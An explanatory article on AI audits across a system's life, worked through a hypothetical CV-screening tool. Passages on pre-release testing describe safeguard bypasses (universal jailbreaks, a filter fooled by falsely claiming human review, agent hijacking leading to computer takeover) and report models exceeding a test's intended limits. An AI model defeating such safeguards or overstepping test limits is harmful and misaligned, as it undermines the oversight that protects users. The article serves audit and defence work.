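# AI Audits Across a System's Life and the Role of Third-Party Assurance

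## What is an AI audit, and what kinds are there over a system's life?

An AI audit is a systematic, evidence-based examination of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated criteria, ending in a reported conclusion. The system might rank job applicants, read medical scans or hold a conversation. The auditor might work for the developer, a customer, a regulator or an independent firm. Some audits check whether a system complies with a law, while others test its developer's claims about it. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare this to the American car industry, where one federal agency checks vehicles against safety rules and another can check the fuel-economy figures that manufacturers publish.

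AI auditing grew out of several older practices. Financial auditors examine a company's accounts on behalf of investors who cannot go through the books themselves, and a British Act of 1844 required company directors to give investors audited statements. Safety auditors inspect factories, airlines and food producers. Social scientists use "audit" to mean a field experiment, such as sending employers pairs of fictitious CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and counting the replies. People from these backgrounds bring different assumptions to AI. Ema, Sato and colleagues (2023) observe in *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* that parties to the discussion often use the same word while assuming different things about what an audit covers and when it takes place.

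### Audit, evaluation, verification, assurance and certification

*Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process in which an auditor obtains objective evidence and judges from it how far the organisation under examination (the auditee) fulfils the audit criteria. The criteria are requirements, which may come from a law, a contract, an industry standard or the auditee's own policies. The evidence consists of records, statements of fact and other information that someone can check. The auditor compares the evidence with the criteria to produce findings, then draws a conclusion from the findings taken together. ISO wrote the guidelines for management systems, which are the policies and processes through which an organisation pursues its objectives, but the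 same approach works well enough for AI. For example, an afternoon spent provoking a chatbot and recording its responses may reveal a great deal, but it is not an audit if there are no criteria to judge the results against.

The choice of criteria can decide an audit's result. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that courts in the United States have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica argued that the tool had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants, meaning that it more often marked those who did not go on to reoffend as likely reoffenders. The developer answered that the scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponded to the same rate of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Both sides relied on the same underlying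 data. When two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect predictor generally cannot meet both standards, so an auditor who has not chosen a criterion beforehand could defend either conclusion.

Several neighbouring terms overlap with "audit" in everyday use. Suppose that a hospital is considering a tool that flags chest X-rays for urgent reading.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluation as any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that operate them. For example, engineers evaluate the X-ray tool when they run it on 5,000 labelled scans and count the cases of pneumonia it misses. To judge whether that count is acceptable, someone must also decide how many misses are too many.

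Verification is narrower and checks whether a particular claim is true. For example, the maker may state that the training data contained none of the hospital's scans, and an inspector can verify this by comparing the training files with the hospital's. Brundage and colleagues use "assessment" for any work that involves evaluation, verification or both, and treat an audit as one kind of assessment. An audit of the X-ray tool would use the hospital's purchasing requirements as its criteria and report which ones the tool meets. Its evidence would include the miss count, the file comparison, interviews and maintenance records.

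Assurance is the justified confidence that an examination gives to people who rely on its conclusion. The hospital's board did not watch the tests and could not have interpreted them, so it relies on the auditor's report for assurance. Assurance comes in degrees, since an auditor who only reads documents can support less confidence than one who also tests the system. Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four assurance levels for the developers of the most capable models.

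Certification is a body's statement that a product, process or organisation meets set requirements. A certifier might examine the toolmaker's quality procedures and issue a certificate that they conform to a published standard. Accreditation recognises that the certifier is competent to issue such certificates. An audit often comes before a certificate, but many audits never lead to one, and an audit that finds serious failings is still a completed audit. In self-certification, a developer can declare that its own system conforms, without using an outside certifier.

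### The parties to an audit

Accountants have worked out in some detail how one organisation can give assurance about another. Their international standard for subjects other than past financial statements is *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). ICAEW, the institute of chartered accountants for England and Wales, says such an engagement typically involves three parties. The responsible party answers for whatever the auditor is examining. The practitioner, here the auditor, gathers the evidence and reaches the conclusion. The users rely on the report.

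The Australian version of the standard, in APESB's *Extract of Standard on Assurance Engagements ASAE 3000* (2014), requires an assurance engagement to aim at raising the confidence of users other than the responsible party. A consultant who attacks a model for a week and reports only to its developer may help the developer greatly, but provides no assurance to anyone outside the company.

With AI, the responsible party is often the developer, but it can also be the organisation that deploys the system. An employer, for example, is responsible for how it uses a hiring tool even if it bought the tool from someone else. The users of the report may be customers, regulators, insurers or investors, but they seldom include the people the system judges. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) makes this criticism of companies' audits of themselves, which tend to follow the concerns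 of regulators and customers. In its example, makers of policing software attend to what police forces need, while the neighbourhoods under surveillance may want something different.

Audits are also conventionally classed as first-, second- or third-party, according to the auditor's relationship to the organisation being audited. ISO describes a first-party audit as one that an organisation conducts on itself or has someone conduct on its behalf. In a second-party audit, the auditor is a customer or another party with an interest in the organisation. In a third-party audit, the auditor is an independent body, such as a certification company or government agency. An audit can still be third-party if the audited organisation pays for it, as companies routinely do for certification.

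Raji and colleagues give AI examples of each kind. A company's own AI ethics team can carry out first-party audits. A public authority carries out a second-party audit when it checks a facial recognition product for bias before buying it, or hires someone else to check. Their third-party examples are the non-profit Business for Social Responsibility, which Facebook engaged in 2018 to assess the company's impact on human rights in Myanmar, and the US Food and Drug Administration, when it examines a medical AI tool before it goes on sale.

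Cen and Alur, by contrast, reserve "third-party" for auditors whom the auditee has not hired, such as regulators, journalists and non-profit groups, and call independent auditors under contract to the auditee "external". On their terms, the Myanmar assessment was an external audit and ProPublica's work on COMPAS would be a third-party audit. Raji and colleagues, however, note that investigations by journalists and academics are not conventionally considered audits at all. The term "external" is used even less consistently. Raji and colleagues apply it to overseers with no employment or contractual tie to the auditee, which is nearly the opposite of Cen and Alur's meaning. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) uses it for audit firms, researchers, civil-society groups and officially appointed assessors alike.

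Here, "third-party" keeps its wider meaning of an auditor independent of both the developer and its customers, regardless of who pays, although payment affects how independent the auditor can be. When a company announces that it passed a third-party or external audit, a reader still has to ask who chose and paid the auditor.

### The life of a system and four kinds of audit

An AI system's life begins with design, when somebody decides what the system is for and whether to build it. The developer then collects and prepares data, trains a model and tests it. After release, while the system is in operation, the developer or the deploying organisation watches for errors and responds to failures. Eventually someone changes the system, perhaps by retraining the model or adding a function. At retirement, the operator shuts the system down, disposes of the data and programs it has kept, and tells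 users what they need to know.

Ema and colleagues condense these steps into four phases: new development, functional change, operation and disposal. They give change its own phase because it happens so often with AI. A model loses accuracy as its input data drift away from its training data, and a changed system may have to go through planning and testing again. A system that keeps learning while in use is also harder to audit, because the same input can produce one output on the day of the audit and another a month later. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

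Four kinds of audit fit onto this life.

| Kind | Trigger | Question | Typical criteria | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive | A planned release or major change | Has the developer identified the risks and put controls in place? | Law, risk-management standards, the developer's own policies | Findings on missing or weak controls, in time for the decision to go ahead |
| Functional | A version complete enough to test; any later change that could alter its behaviour | Does the system do what its specification or its developer says it does? | The specification, technical documentation, published claims | Results for each requirement, with the version and the test conditions |
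| Validation | A plan to use the system for a particular purpose, or a change in who uses it and on whom | Is the system fit for this use, with these people, data and conditions? | The needs of the use, such as tolerable error rates and equal treatment of the groups affected | A conclusion limited to that use, often with conditions attached |
| Corrective | An incident, a complaint or an adverse finding | What caused the failure, and does the remedy work? | The requirement that the system or organisation breached, and the plan for putting it right | An account of the cause, test results for the remedy, and a decision to close the case or keep it open |

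The four kinds of audit do not follow a fixed order. A system needs another preventive audit after a major change. A new customer may need a new validation audit even if the system has not changed. A corrective audit starts from an event in operation, but it can trace the problem back to the training data or the original design. A developer's own staff, a customer or an outside firm can carry out any of the four.

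Retirement has no audit of its own here, but a preventive audit can check that a retirement plan exists, and a corrective audit may recommend retiring the system sooner. The earliest stage, design, tends to get too little attention. Ema and colleagues noted in 2023 that external auditors mostly came in after development, when the decision to build had already been made. They suggested that external audits may need to cover the planning phase and examine whether the service was appropriate at all.

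### Where the words come from

"Preventive" and "corrective" come from accounting, where they describe controls. A preventive control stops an error or fraud from happening, as when one employee orders goods and a different one approves the payment. A corrective control repairs the damage and deals with the cause. Accountants also use detective controls, which find errors that preventive controls missed, as when a company compares its ledger with its bank statement each month. The fourfold division of AI audits has no "detective" audit, because functional and validation audits do most of the detecting. The accounting terms also fit audits a little loosely, because a control acts on the business directly, while an audit examines and reports. A preventive audit therefore prevents harm only if someone acts on its findings.

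The term "functional" comes from engineering. Before a buyer accepts a complex product, such as aircraft control software, a functional configuration audit checks the test records to confirm that the product performs as specified. A companion physical configuration audit compares the built product with its drawings and documents.

In software engineering, "validation" is paired with "verification". Barry Boehm is usually credited with the standard distinction, in which verification checks whether the team is building the product right and validation checks whether it is building the right product. Verification in this sense means checking conformity to a specification, which is close to what a functional audit does and more specific than what Brundage and colleagues mean by the word. Machine-learning practitioners also use "validation" for checking a model on held-back data while they are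 still adjusting it. That is an evaluation, and it doesn't show whether the model suits a given hospital or employer.

A functional audit checks whether a system was built to specification, while a validation audit checks whether it is fit for use. *A Pragmatic Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Ellul, McCarthy and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a program that identifies dog breeds from photographs. Its code has no bugs, and it learns from its training data as its programmers intended. But it doesn't first check whether the animal is a dog, so it may name a dog breed when given a picture of a cat. If the specification covers only photographs of dogs, a functional audit might find nothing wrong. A validation audit for an animal shelter that also takes in cats would find the fault quickly.

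The two audits can also disagree in the opposite direction. If a transcription system's specification requires an answer within one second and the system takes two, it fails a functional audit, but it may still work well in an office where nobody needs the transcript until the afternoon.

The gap between the two is often narrower in conventional software, because programmers write out the rules the system will follow and a careful specification can cover most of them. A learned system learns much of its behaviour from examples. Ellul and colleagues list several ways in which correctly written code can still lead to wrong behaviour, including too little training, skewed or unbalanced data, and a model too simple for its task. A line-by-line review of the code would not reveal these problems. A functional auditor therefore needs to test behaviour as well as read code, and may find that the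 specification does not cover the cases that matter most to a particular user.

### Other ways of dividing the field

These four categories are a working vocabulary rather than a settled standard. Other writers and at least one government have divided AI audits differently, sometimes using the same terms for different categories.

Malta's official AI certification scheme uses two kinds of audit. Ellul and colleagues, several of whom were officers of the Malta Digital Innovation Authority, described the scheme in 2021 and believed it was the first national AI assurance framework put into effect by an authority with legal powers. A developer seeking a certificate writes a "blueprint" that sets out what the system does, how it works and what its limits are, then appoints an independent systems auditor approved by the authority. The Type 1 audit, typically the first, focuses on whether the system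 functions correctly, which the auditor checks mainly by reviewing the code against the blueprint. In the later Type 2 audit, which renews the assurance, the auditor examines live data and the running system to judge whether the earlier conclusions have held over the period under audit. The scheme requires a secure log of the system's inputs and outputs, called a forensic node, partly to provide this evidence. In both audits, the auditor works under ISAE 3000 and reports to the authority, which decides whether to issue the certificate. Every material change requires a follow-up audit, and the certificate must be renewed every two years. The scheme is voluntary unless another authority requires it, as the health authority did for Malta's COVID-19 contact-tracing app.

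Type 1 resembles a functional audit but includes some preventive work, because the auditors also examine how the developer designed the system and handled its risks. Type 2 matches none of the four kinds exactly. It repeats the functional check under live conditions, and it comes close to validation only to the extent that the blueprint describes the actual use. Accountants use the same two labels for their reports on service companies, where Type 1 covers the design of controls at a given date and Type 2 covers their operation over a period.

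Many researchers divide audits by whether they take place before or after deployment. *AI auditing* (2024) distinguishes three stages: before deployment, during a cycle of redesign and restricted redeployment, and after widespread use. Vadlamani and colleagues focus on the period after deployment, and adapt a list of six targets from a US National Institute of Standards and Technology report on monitoring: functional performance, operations, interaction between people and AI, safety and security, legal compliance, and large-scale impact. Their "functional audit" checks whether a system continues to perform reliably in the real world. This covers much of what the fourfold division assigns to validation, so the term in their work does not necessarily mean a test against a specification.

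Cen and Alur distinguish retrospective audits, which evaluate how a system has behaved, from prospective audits, which either take place before deployment or test the system on situations that have not yet arisen. This differs from dividing audits into those done before and after deployment, because a prospective audit can happen at either stage. For example, an audit that tests a system on invented emergencies is prospective even if the system has been in service for three years.

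Audits also differ in what they examine. A process audit examines how an organisation works, including its rules, approvals and staff training. A technology audit examines the system itself. Ema and colleagues separate the two because their methods differ so much, and warn that an auditor who starts without agreement on which parts to examine will fail to meet someone's expectations. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "audit" only for the technology side and "assurance" for both together, partly because "audit" suggests punishment after the event. Under that usage, much of a preventive audit would not count as an audit. Audits of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are also divided into three layers. A governance audit examines the company that builds the model, a model audit examines the model before others build on it, and an application audit examines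 a particular product that uses it.

| Division | Preventive | Functional | Validation | Corrective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before or after deployment | Before a release or change | Mostly before, with repeats after changes | Before a particular use begins, and again during it | After |
| Prospective or retrospective | Prospective | Prospective, since the auditor chooses the test cases | Prospective in a trial, retrospective on live records | Retrospective on the cause, prospective on the remedy |
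| Process or technology | Mainly process | Mainly technology | Technology, together with the people and routines around it | Both |
| Governance, model or application | Mainly governance | Model, or application if the specification covers a whole product | Application | Whichever layer failed |

Validation and corrective audits fit least well, since they span almost every line. A validation audit examines a particular use, which involves the software, the staff who act on its output and the people it affects. A corrective audit examines whatever caused the problem. Audits also differ in their criteria. Verma and colleagues refer to ethical, legal and technical standards, any of which can apply in any of the four kinds of audit.

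### A CV-screening system

A hypothetical system reads CVs and scores each applicant from 0 to 100 against a job description. Its developer trained it on five years of hiring decisions by office-based employers, and promises in the specification that it handles CVs in English and French and ignores names, photographs and dates of birth. A hospital group that receives 20,000 applications a year wants to buy it, and plans to have its recruiters read only CVs that score 60 or more.

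## What does a preventive audit check before a system is released?

In a preventive audit, auditors look for missed risks and weak controls. They mainly read documents, interview staff and ask for proof, although they may run some tests. They start with the system's purpose, because nobody can judge whether the training data are suitable until someone has written that purpose down. Suppose the CV-screening system's auditor arrives two months before the hospital group plans to switch it on.

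### From intended use to training data

The auditor first asks for a written statement of the intended use: who will use the system, on whom, and for what decision. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, borrow this idea from medical device regulation and point out that the same algorithm can carry very different risks when it is used to find cats or tumours. The hospital group, for example, plans to use the CV score as a cut-off. If the developer assumed that recruiters would read every CV alongside the score, the developer's risk assessment covers a different use.

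The auditor next considers foreseeable misuse, which need not be malicious. Managers might use the scores to choose staff for redundancy. Applicants might paste the job advertisement into their CVs in white text that the software can read but a person cannot see. Raji and colleagues expect designers to anticipate such misuse and cite research that found large gaps between the intended and actual uses of algorithms in criminal justice and web journalism. The auditor can look for these gaps in sales presentations and in interviews with customers.

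The developer writes the risk assessment and the auditor checks it. A common method from safety engineering is failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways each part could fail, work out the consequences, and rank the failures by likelihood and severity. The auditor looks for missing failures and unjustified rankings. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, suggest tracing each risk step by step from its source to the harm. For example, a nurse who trained in Manila lists a qualification that the software does not recognise, so she scores 48, no recruiter sees her CV, and the hospital loses a nurse it needed. A control at any step could prevent the harm, and if the developer has none, the auditor reports that as a finding.

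The auditor then asks where the training data came from, whether the developer had the right to use them, whom the data leave out and what the model learned to predict. The CV system was trained on data from office-based employers, so it may have seen few nurses or porters. It learned to predict whom those employers hired, which is different from who did the job well. If they favoured men for senior posts, the model could learn that preference even though it ignores names, because CVs can also reveal gender by mentioning a women's college or maternity leave.

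Some design choices are value judgements. Whoever set the cut-off at 60 accepted losing some good applicants to save recruiters' time. The auditor asks who made that choice and on what evidence. When no record exists, Raji and colleagues would let the auditor require the team to write one retrospectively, though that record can only include what people remember.

### Design effectiveness and operating effectiveness

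For each serious risk, the auditor finds the control meant to deal with it. Gomez and colleagues describe two separate judgements auditors make about a control. Design effectiveness is whether the control would deal with the risk if people carried it out as planned. Operating effectiveness is whether it works in practice.

Suppose that each month a recruiter will read 50 randomly chosen CVs that scored below 60, and will suspend the cut-off if more than five of those applicants deserved an interview. The auditor can calculate whether this control would work. If the system wrongly rejects 5% of low-scoring applicants, a sample of 50 will include an average of 2.5 wrongly rejected applicants, and the chance of finding more than five is about 4% in any month. With 12,000 low scores a year, the hospital could lose 600 suitable applicants in a year without triggering the check. The auditor can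 therefore identify the design flaw before anyone uses the control. Suspending the cut-off after finding more than two would raise the monthly chance of suspension to about 46%.

The improved control might still not operate in practice. The recruiter may go on leave, or a manager may tell them to carry on after they find nine mistaken rejections. To show that the control operates, the auditor needs several months of records, including the samples, the recruiter's judgements and any suspensions. These records don't exist before release, so a preventive audit can often reach a conclusion only about the control's design.

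Gomez and colleagues describe the case of Equifax, an American credit-reporting company that suffered a major data breach in 2017. Equifax had risk registers and written policies for handling incidents, but it left known vulnerabilities unpatched and attackers exploited them. An auditor who read only the policies could have found nothing wrong.

Before release, an auditor can get some evidence of how a control operates from a pilot, a drill, or the same control's history on an older product. OpenAI ran a drill before launching ChatGPT Agent, which browses the web and runs programs for its user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the company sent two days of traffic from red teamers, people recruited to attack the system, through its process for catching abusers. Every active red teamer was queued for human review, and staff banned their accounts. The drill shows that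 the process can work, but it is weaker evidence about whether staff would spot one patient attacker among months of ordinary traffic.

### Could the release decision have been "no"?

A release gate is a point at which named people must approve a system before its release. To test the gate, the auditor asks what result would have stopped the release. If nobody can name one, the approval was probably a formality. The auditor also checks whether the company set its limits before seeing the test results, whether those results reached the decision-makers in time, and whether an executive could overrule them without leaving a record. Past delays and cancellations are good evidence that a gate can stop a release. A record of nothing but approvals is harder to interpret, since every system may have deserved approval.

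Gomez and colleagues list release gates and override powers among the things internal auditors should examine. They also treat a release without the required safety sign-offs as grounds for an unscheduled review.

At the hospital group, the auditor might find that managers have signed a contract with the developer and arranged for half the recruiters to move to other work on the launch date. A manager still has the formal power to reject the system, but doing so would leave thousands of applications unread. The auditor could recommend keeping enough recruiters to read every CV for the first three months, so that applications would still be read if a manager rejected the system.

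### The 2020 internal audit framework

Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, published one of the early step-by-step procedures for auditing an AI product before launch. A company's own employees carry out the audit, judging the product against the company's stated ethical principles. Raji and colleagues describe the process as "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical". It has five stages and is called SMACTR, after their initials.

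| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Review the intended use and the harm it could cause | Product requirements, ethical review, social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Identify and interview the people involved, and begin the failure analysis | Stakeholder map, interview records, overview of the system |
| Artifact collection | Check that the development records exist | Checklist, model card (the model's uses and performance), datasheet (the data's origin and contents) |
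| Testing | Try to provoke the failures that the analysis predicted | Test results, chart of risks by likelihood and severity |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles and decide what to change | Mitigation plan, design history file, summary report |

The paper works through two invented projects. The first is a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. The auditors find that about 78% of the people in its training images are 45 or younger, and that the booth may not work for people who express themselves differently, including some autistic people. The company could retrain the model, leave the smile trigger off by default, and go ahead. The second is a tool that screens reports of child abuse, where a false alarm could separate a family and a missed case could leave a child in danger. After the audit, the company might cancel this project.

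Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the company they examine. They also leave open how close a system's results for different groups must be before the auditor can call them acceptable, and a company's principles rarely include a number.

Later work examines the whole organisation rather than the individual product. Gomez and colleagues want internal auditors to report directly to the board and to cover three layers: the model, the technical systems around it, and the people and committees that govern it. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, focuses on independent outside auditors and includes models that a company uses internally but has not released. For the most capable models, an audit timed to the public launch may come too late, because employees may already have been using the model for months.

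### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use under stated conditions. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms have written them for decades. The developer makes one main claim, supports it with narrower claims, and gives evidence for each. A completed checklist may not explain why the checked items make the system safe, but a safety case must. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) asked AI developers to make verifiable claims, a similar idea on a smaller scale. These are falsifiable statements whose likelihood people can judge from evidence and argument.

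OpenAI's published reasoning about ChatGPT Agent has much the same structure. The company had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but as a precaution it applied the safeguards it reserves for systems that can. Its main claim was that these safeguards prevented users from causing severe harm by the routes its experts had identified. The table shows part of the argument, with questions an auditor might ask.

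| Supporting claim | OpenAI's evidence | An auditor's question |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives safe answers to dangerous requests | 87.9% of its answers were safe on difficult prompts from red teamers with relevant doctorates | What stops the other 12.1%? |
| Two automated monitors block what the model lets through | One caught 96% of biology-related content; the other caught 83.8% of dangerous content in a deliberately hard test | Could one trick defeat the model and both monitors? |
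| Staff ban persistent attackers before they learn enough to cause harm | The two-day drill, and an analysis suggesting that an attacker would need weeks or months | What if an expert needs only an afternoon? |

The model gives an unsafe answer 12.1% of the time, and the two monitors together miss about 20% of unsafe answers. Multiplying these rates to estimate that unsafe answers get through 2.4% of the time assumes that the safeguards fail independently, and OpenAI measured them on different sets of examples. Attackers also don't choose prompts at random. Someone with a universal jailbreak, a single technique that defeats safeguards across many requests, can expect to succeed far more often than 2.4% of the time. FAR.AI, an outside research group that tested the system for 40 hours, found three ways past some of the defences but not all of them. It warned that the heavy reliance on monitoring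 could be a single point of failure, though it also judged the system more resilient than others it had tested comparably.

The auditor also checks whether the evidence is strong enough to support the conclusions the developer needs to draw from it. OpenAI gave people with scientific training outside biology two quizzes on making biological weapons, one with ordinary search tools and one with ChatGPT Agent. Average scores with the agent were about six percentage points higher on one topic and one point lower on the other. OpenAI had designed the study to detect a large effect and did not find one. The study could have missed a smaller effect, which might still matter in a product with millions of users.

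### Government testing before release

Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test frontier models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. Their tests are evaluations, which can supply evidence for a preventive audit. In an early example in 2024, AISI and CAISI's predecessor jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model and, according to NIST, the US standards agency, shared their findings with the company before the public release.

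ChatGPT Agent is the clearest documented case of repairs before a launch. Over four rounds of testing and patching, AISI found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of the product, and OpenAI reported on launch day that it had patched all seven. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that AISI sent the company more than a dozen vulnerability reports in work that ran from May 2025 through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. Some of the flaws let harmful material into or out of the product without triggering moderation. The testers could read the safety monitor's reasoning and use versions of the model with some guardrails removed, so they found weaknesses that an ordinary attacker would have struggled to find.

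Before Anthropic deployed Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, both institutes also tested the filters it uses to block dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a filter that testers could bypass by falsely stating that a human had already reviewed the content. Another attack led the company to redesign its safeguards instead of fixing a single flaw. Anthropic says testers found flaws both before and after deployment, but does not say which of these they found before deployment.

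Most of this detail comes from the companies, which benefit from being seen to cooperate. The AI Security Institute's post *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms the work and the deep access but refers readers to the companies for details. The accounts are good evidence that outside testers found real faults in time for developers to fix them, but much weaker evidence about how many faults remained.

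An auditor who relies on such tests also has to know which version of the system the testers used. OpenAI (2026) notes that some cyber evaluations deliberately lower a model's safeguards to measure its capabilities, so the results do not describe the product that customers receive. The tests also carry risks. Two of the company's outside testing partners identified incidents in which a model went beyond the intended limits of the test.

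Government testing works as a release gate only if the government can stop the release. A 2026 US executive order created a voluntary 30-day review period for frontier models but gave officials no power to block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The White House finalised its testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

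Access can also depend on politics. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until it had taken steps to secure American systems, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). By 11 October the White House had reversed that decision, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

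### Risks that appear only in use

The main objection to preventive audits is that some risks appear only once people use the system. Hospital recruiters might treat a score of 90 as proof of competence and stop checking references. Applicants might learn which phrases raise their scores. Auditors can also miss faults even when they have good early access. CAISI studied ChatGPT Agent before its launch, but found two new security flaws when it attacked the released product. The team combined these flaws with a trick that hijacks the agent to build an attack that worked about half the time and could take over the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

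An auditor can check in advance whether the developer is ready for surprises, even though the objection is right about what an auditor can predict. OpenAI could respond quickly to CAISI because it had a way to receive the report and people able to act on it. For the CV system, the auditor can ask who will watch the scores, who will hear applicants' complaints, and how quickly the hospital could go back to reading every CV. A launch limited to clerical jobs would reveal some problems while exposing fewer applicants to them.

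Brundage and colleagues add that auditors should state the assumptions behind their findings, and that the findings should lapse when an important assumption no longer holds. They also recommend a fresh review after each new release or serious incident. The CV auditor's approval might cover clerical jobs, CVs in English or French, the current version of the model and a cut-off of 60. If the hospital raised the cut-off to 70, the approval would no longer apply.

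This only helps if someone notices the change, and it works better for harms that the hospital can reverse. A recruiter can return to a rejected CV if the post is still open, but no later review can undo the release of instructions for making a weapon. When the possible harm is severe and permanent, the developer needs stronger evidence before release, and uncertainty about how people will use the system becomes a reason to delay.

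## How does a functional audit test what a system does?

A functional auditor runs the CV-scoring software and compares its behaviour with what the developer promised, whereas a preventive auditor can review the hospital group's plans without seeing the software run. Much of the functional auditor's work comes before the first run, because developers often word their promises too loosely to test.

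### From a claim to a verdict

According to its specification, the CV-screening system ignores names. To test this claim, the auditor first restates it as a measurable property: changing only the name on a CV should leave its score unchanged. The auditor then chooses a metric, a sample and a rule for deciding the result. Suppose the developer also promises in a brochure that the system is "fair to applicants of every background". The table shows the same steps for both claims.

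| Step | "Ignores names" | "Fair to applicants of every background" |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable property | The score stays the same when only the name changes | Applicants from groups A and B reach the cut-off of 60 at similar rates |
| Metric | Share of CVs whose score changes | Ratio of the two selection rates, and the gap between them |
| Sample | 300 past CVs, each submitted under two names | 2,000 past applications, 1,000 from each group |
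| Uncertainty | Highest failure rate that fits the results | 95% intervals for the ratio and the gap |
| Verdict | Fail if any score changes | Investigate if the ratio is below 0.80 |

The brochure's claim needs more judgement, because "fair" could mean several things and the developer would probably prefer a meaning that its system satisfies. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to set their own metrics and criteria. Safety claims are even harder to test. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that regulations already define some measures of fairness, while much safety research relies on people recognising unsafe behaviour when they see it. An auditor testing whether a chatbot is "safe" has to define which answers are unsafe before counting them.

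The auditor should also set the pass mark before seeing the results. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) does this for software that shortlists CVs. A ratio of at least 0.80 passes, and one between 0.70 and 0.80 calls for investigation. The paper also labels each threshold as taken directly from regulation, extended from it by analogy, or chosen as policy, so readers can tell which numbers have legal backing.

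### What zero failures can show

Even if none of the 300 scores changes when the auditor swaps the names, the true failure rate could be above zero. If the system reacted to names on 1% of CVs, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent trials would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%. At 20,000 applications a year, almost 200 applicants could still be affected.

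If a system has no failures in *n* trials, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a failure.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that they resemble the cases the claim covers. Three hundred small variations on ten CVs contain much less information than 300 different CVs. Swapping one common English name for another would tell an auditor little about how the system treats Filipino names.

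The wording of a test can strongly affect a language model's results. AISI tested whether models disclose that they are AI systems when people ask. Disclosure rates among 17 text models ranged from 8% to 92% for direct questions. The phrasing of the question explained 26–37% of the variation in responses, while the choice of model explained 10–18%. An auditor who asked one question 300 times could measure the disclosure rate for that wording precisely and still misjudge how often the model discloses overall.

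### Selection rates and sampling error

For the fairness claim, suppose that 400 of the 1,000 applicants in group A score 60 or more, and 300 of the 1,000 in group B do. The selection rates are 0.40 and 0.30. The impact ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher one, or 0.75. The gap between the rates is 0.10, or ten percentage points.

Another 2,000 applicants would have given slightly different figures. To estimate how different, the auditor calculates the standard error of the gap:

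√(0.40 × 0.60 / 1,000 + 0.30 × 0.70 / 1,000) ≈ 0.021

A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured gap, from about 0.06 to 0.14. Zero lies well outside it, so chance alone is a poor explanation for the difference. The same selection rates would be far less informative with only 50 applicants in each group.

| | 1,000 applicants per group | 50 applicants per group |
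|---|---|---|
| Selected from A and B | 400 and 300 | 20 and 15 |
| Impact ratio | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 95% interval for the ratio | 0.66 to 0.85 | 0.44 to 1.29 |
| Gap | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 95% interval for the gap | 0.06 to 0.14 | −0.09 to 0.29 |

With 50 applicants per group, the confidence interval for the gap in selection rates includes zero. The result fits a system that treats the groups alike, but it also fits one that selects group B far less often. The auditor should report the result as inconclusive and look for more data.

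Even with the larger sample, the interval for the ratio includes 0.80, so the auditor can be confident that the rates differ but not that the true ratio is below 0.80.

A difference in selection rates also doesn't show whether the system treats equally suitable applicants differently. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes the equal opportunity difference, which compares selection rates among suitable applicants only. Suppose that 450 applicants in group A and 300 in group B are suitable, and the system selects 360 and 240 of them. It selects 80% of suitable applicants in each group, so the equal opportunity difference is zero even if the overall impact ratio is 0.75. However, the auditor needs a reliable record of who was suitable to calculate this measure, and past hiring decisions may contain the same bias the auditor is looking for.

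### The four-fifths rule and its limits

The 0.80 threshold comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US agencies adopted in 1978. Federal agencies generally treat it as evidence of adverse impact when the selection rate for a race, sex or ethnic group is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate (Equal Employment Opportunity Commission [EEOC], 2024). The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how existing requirements may apply to AI selection tools. New York City's bias audits of hiring tools also use impact ratios.

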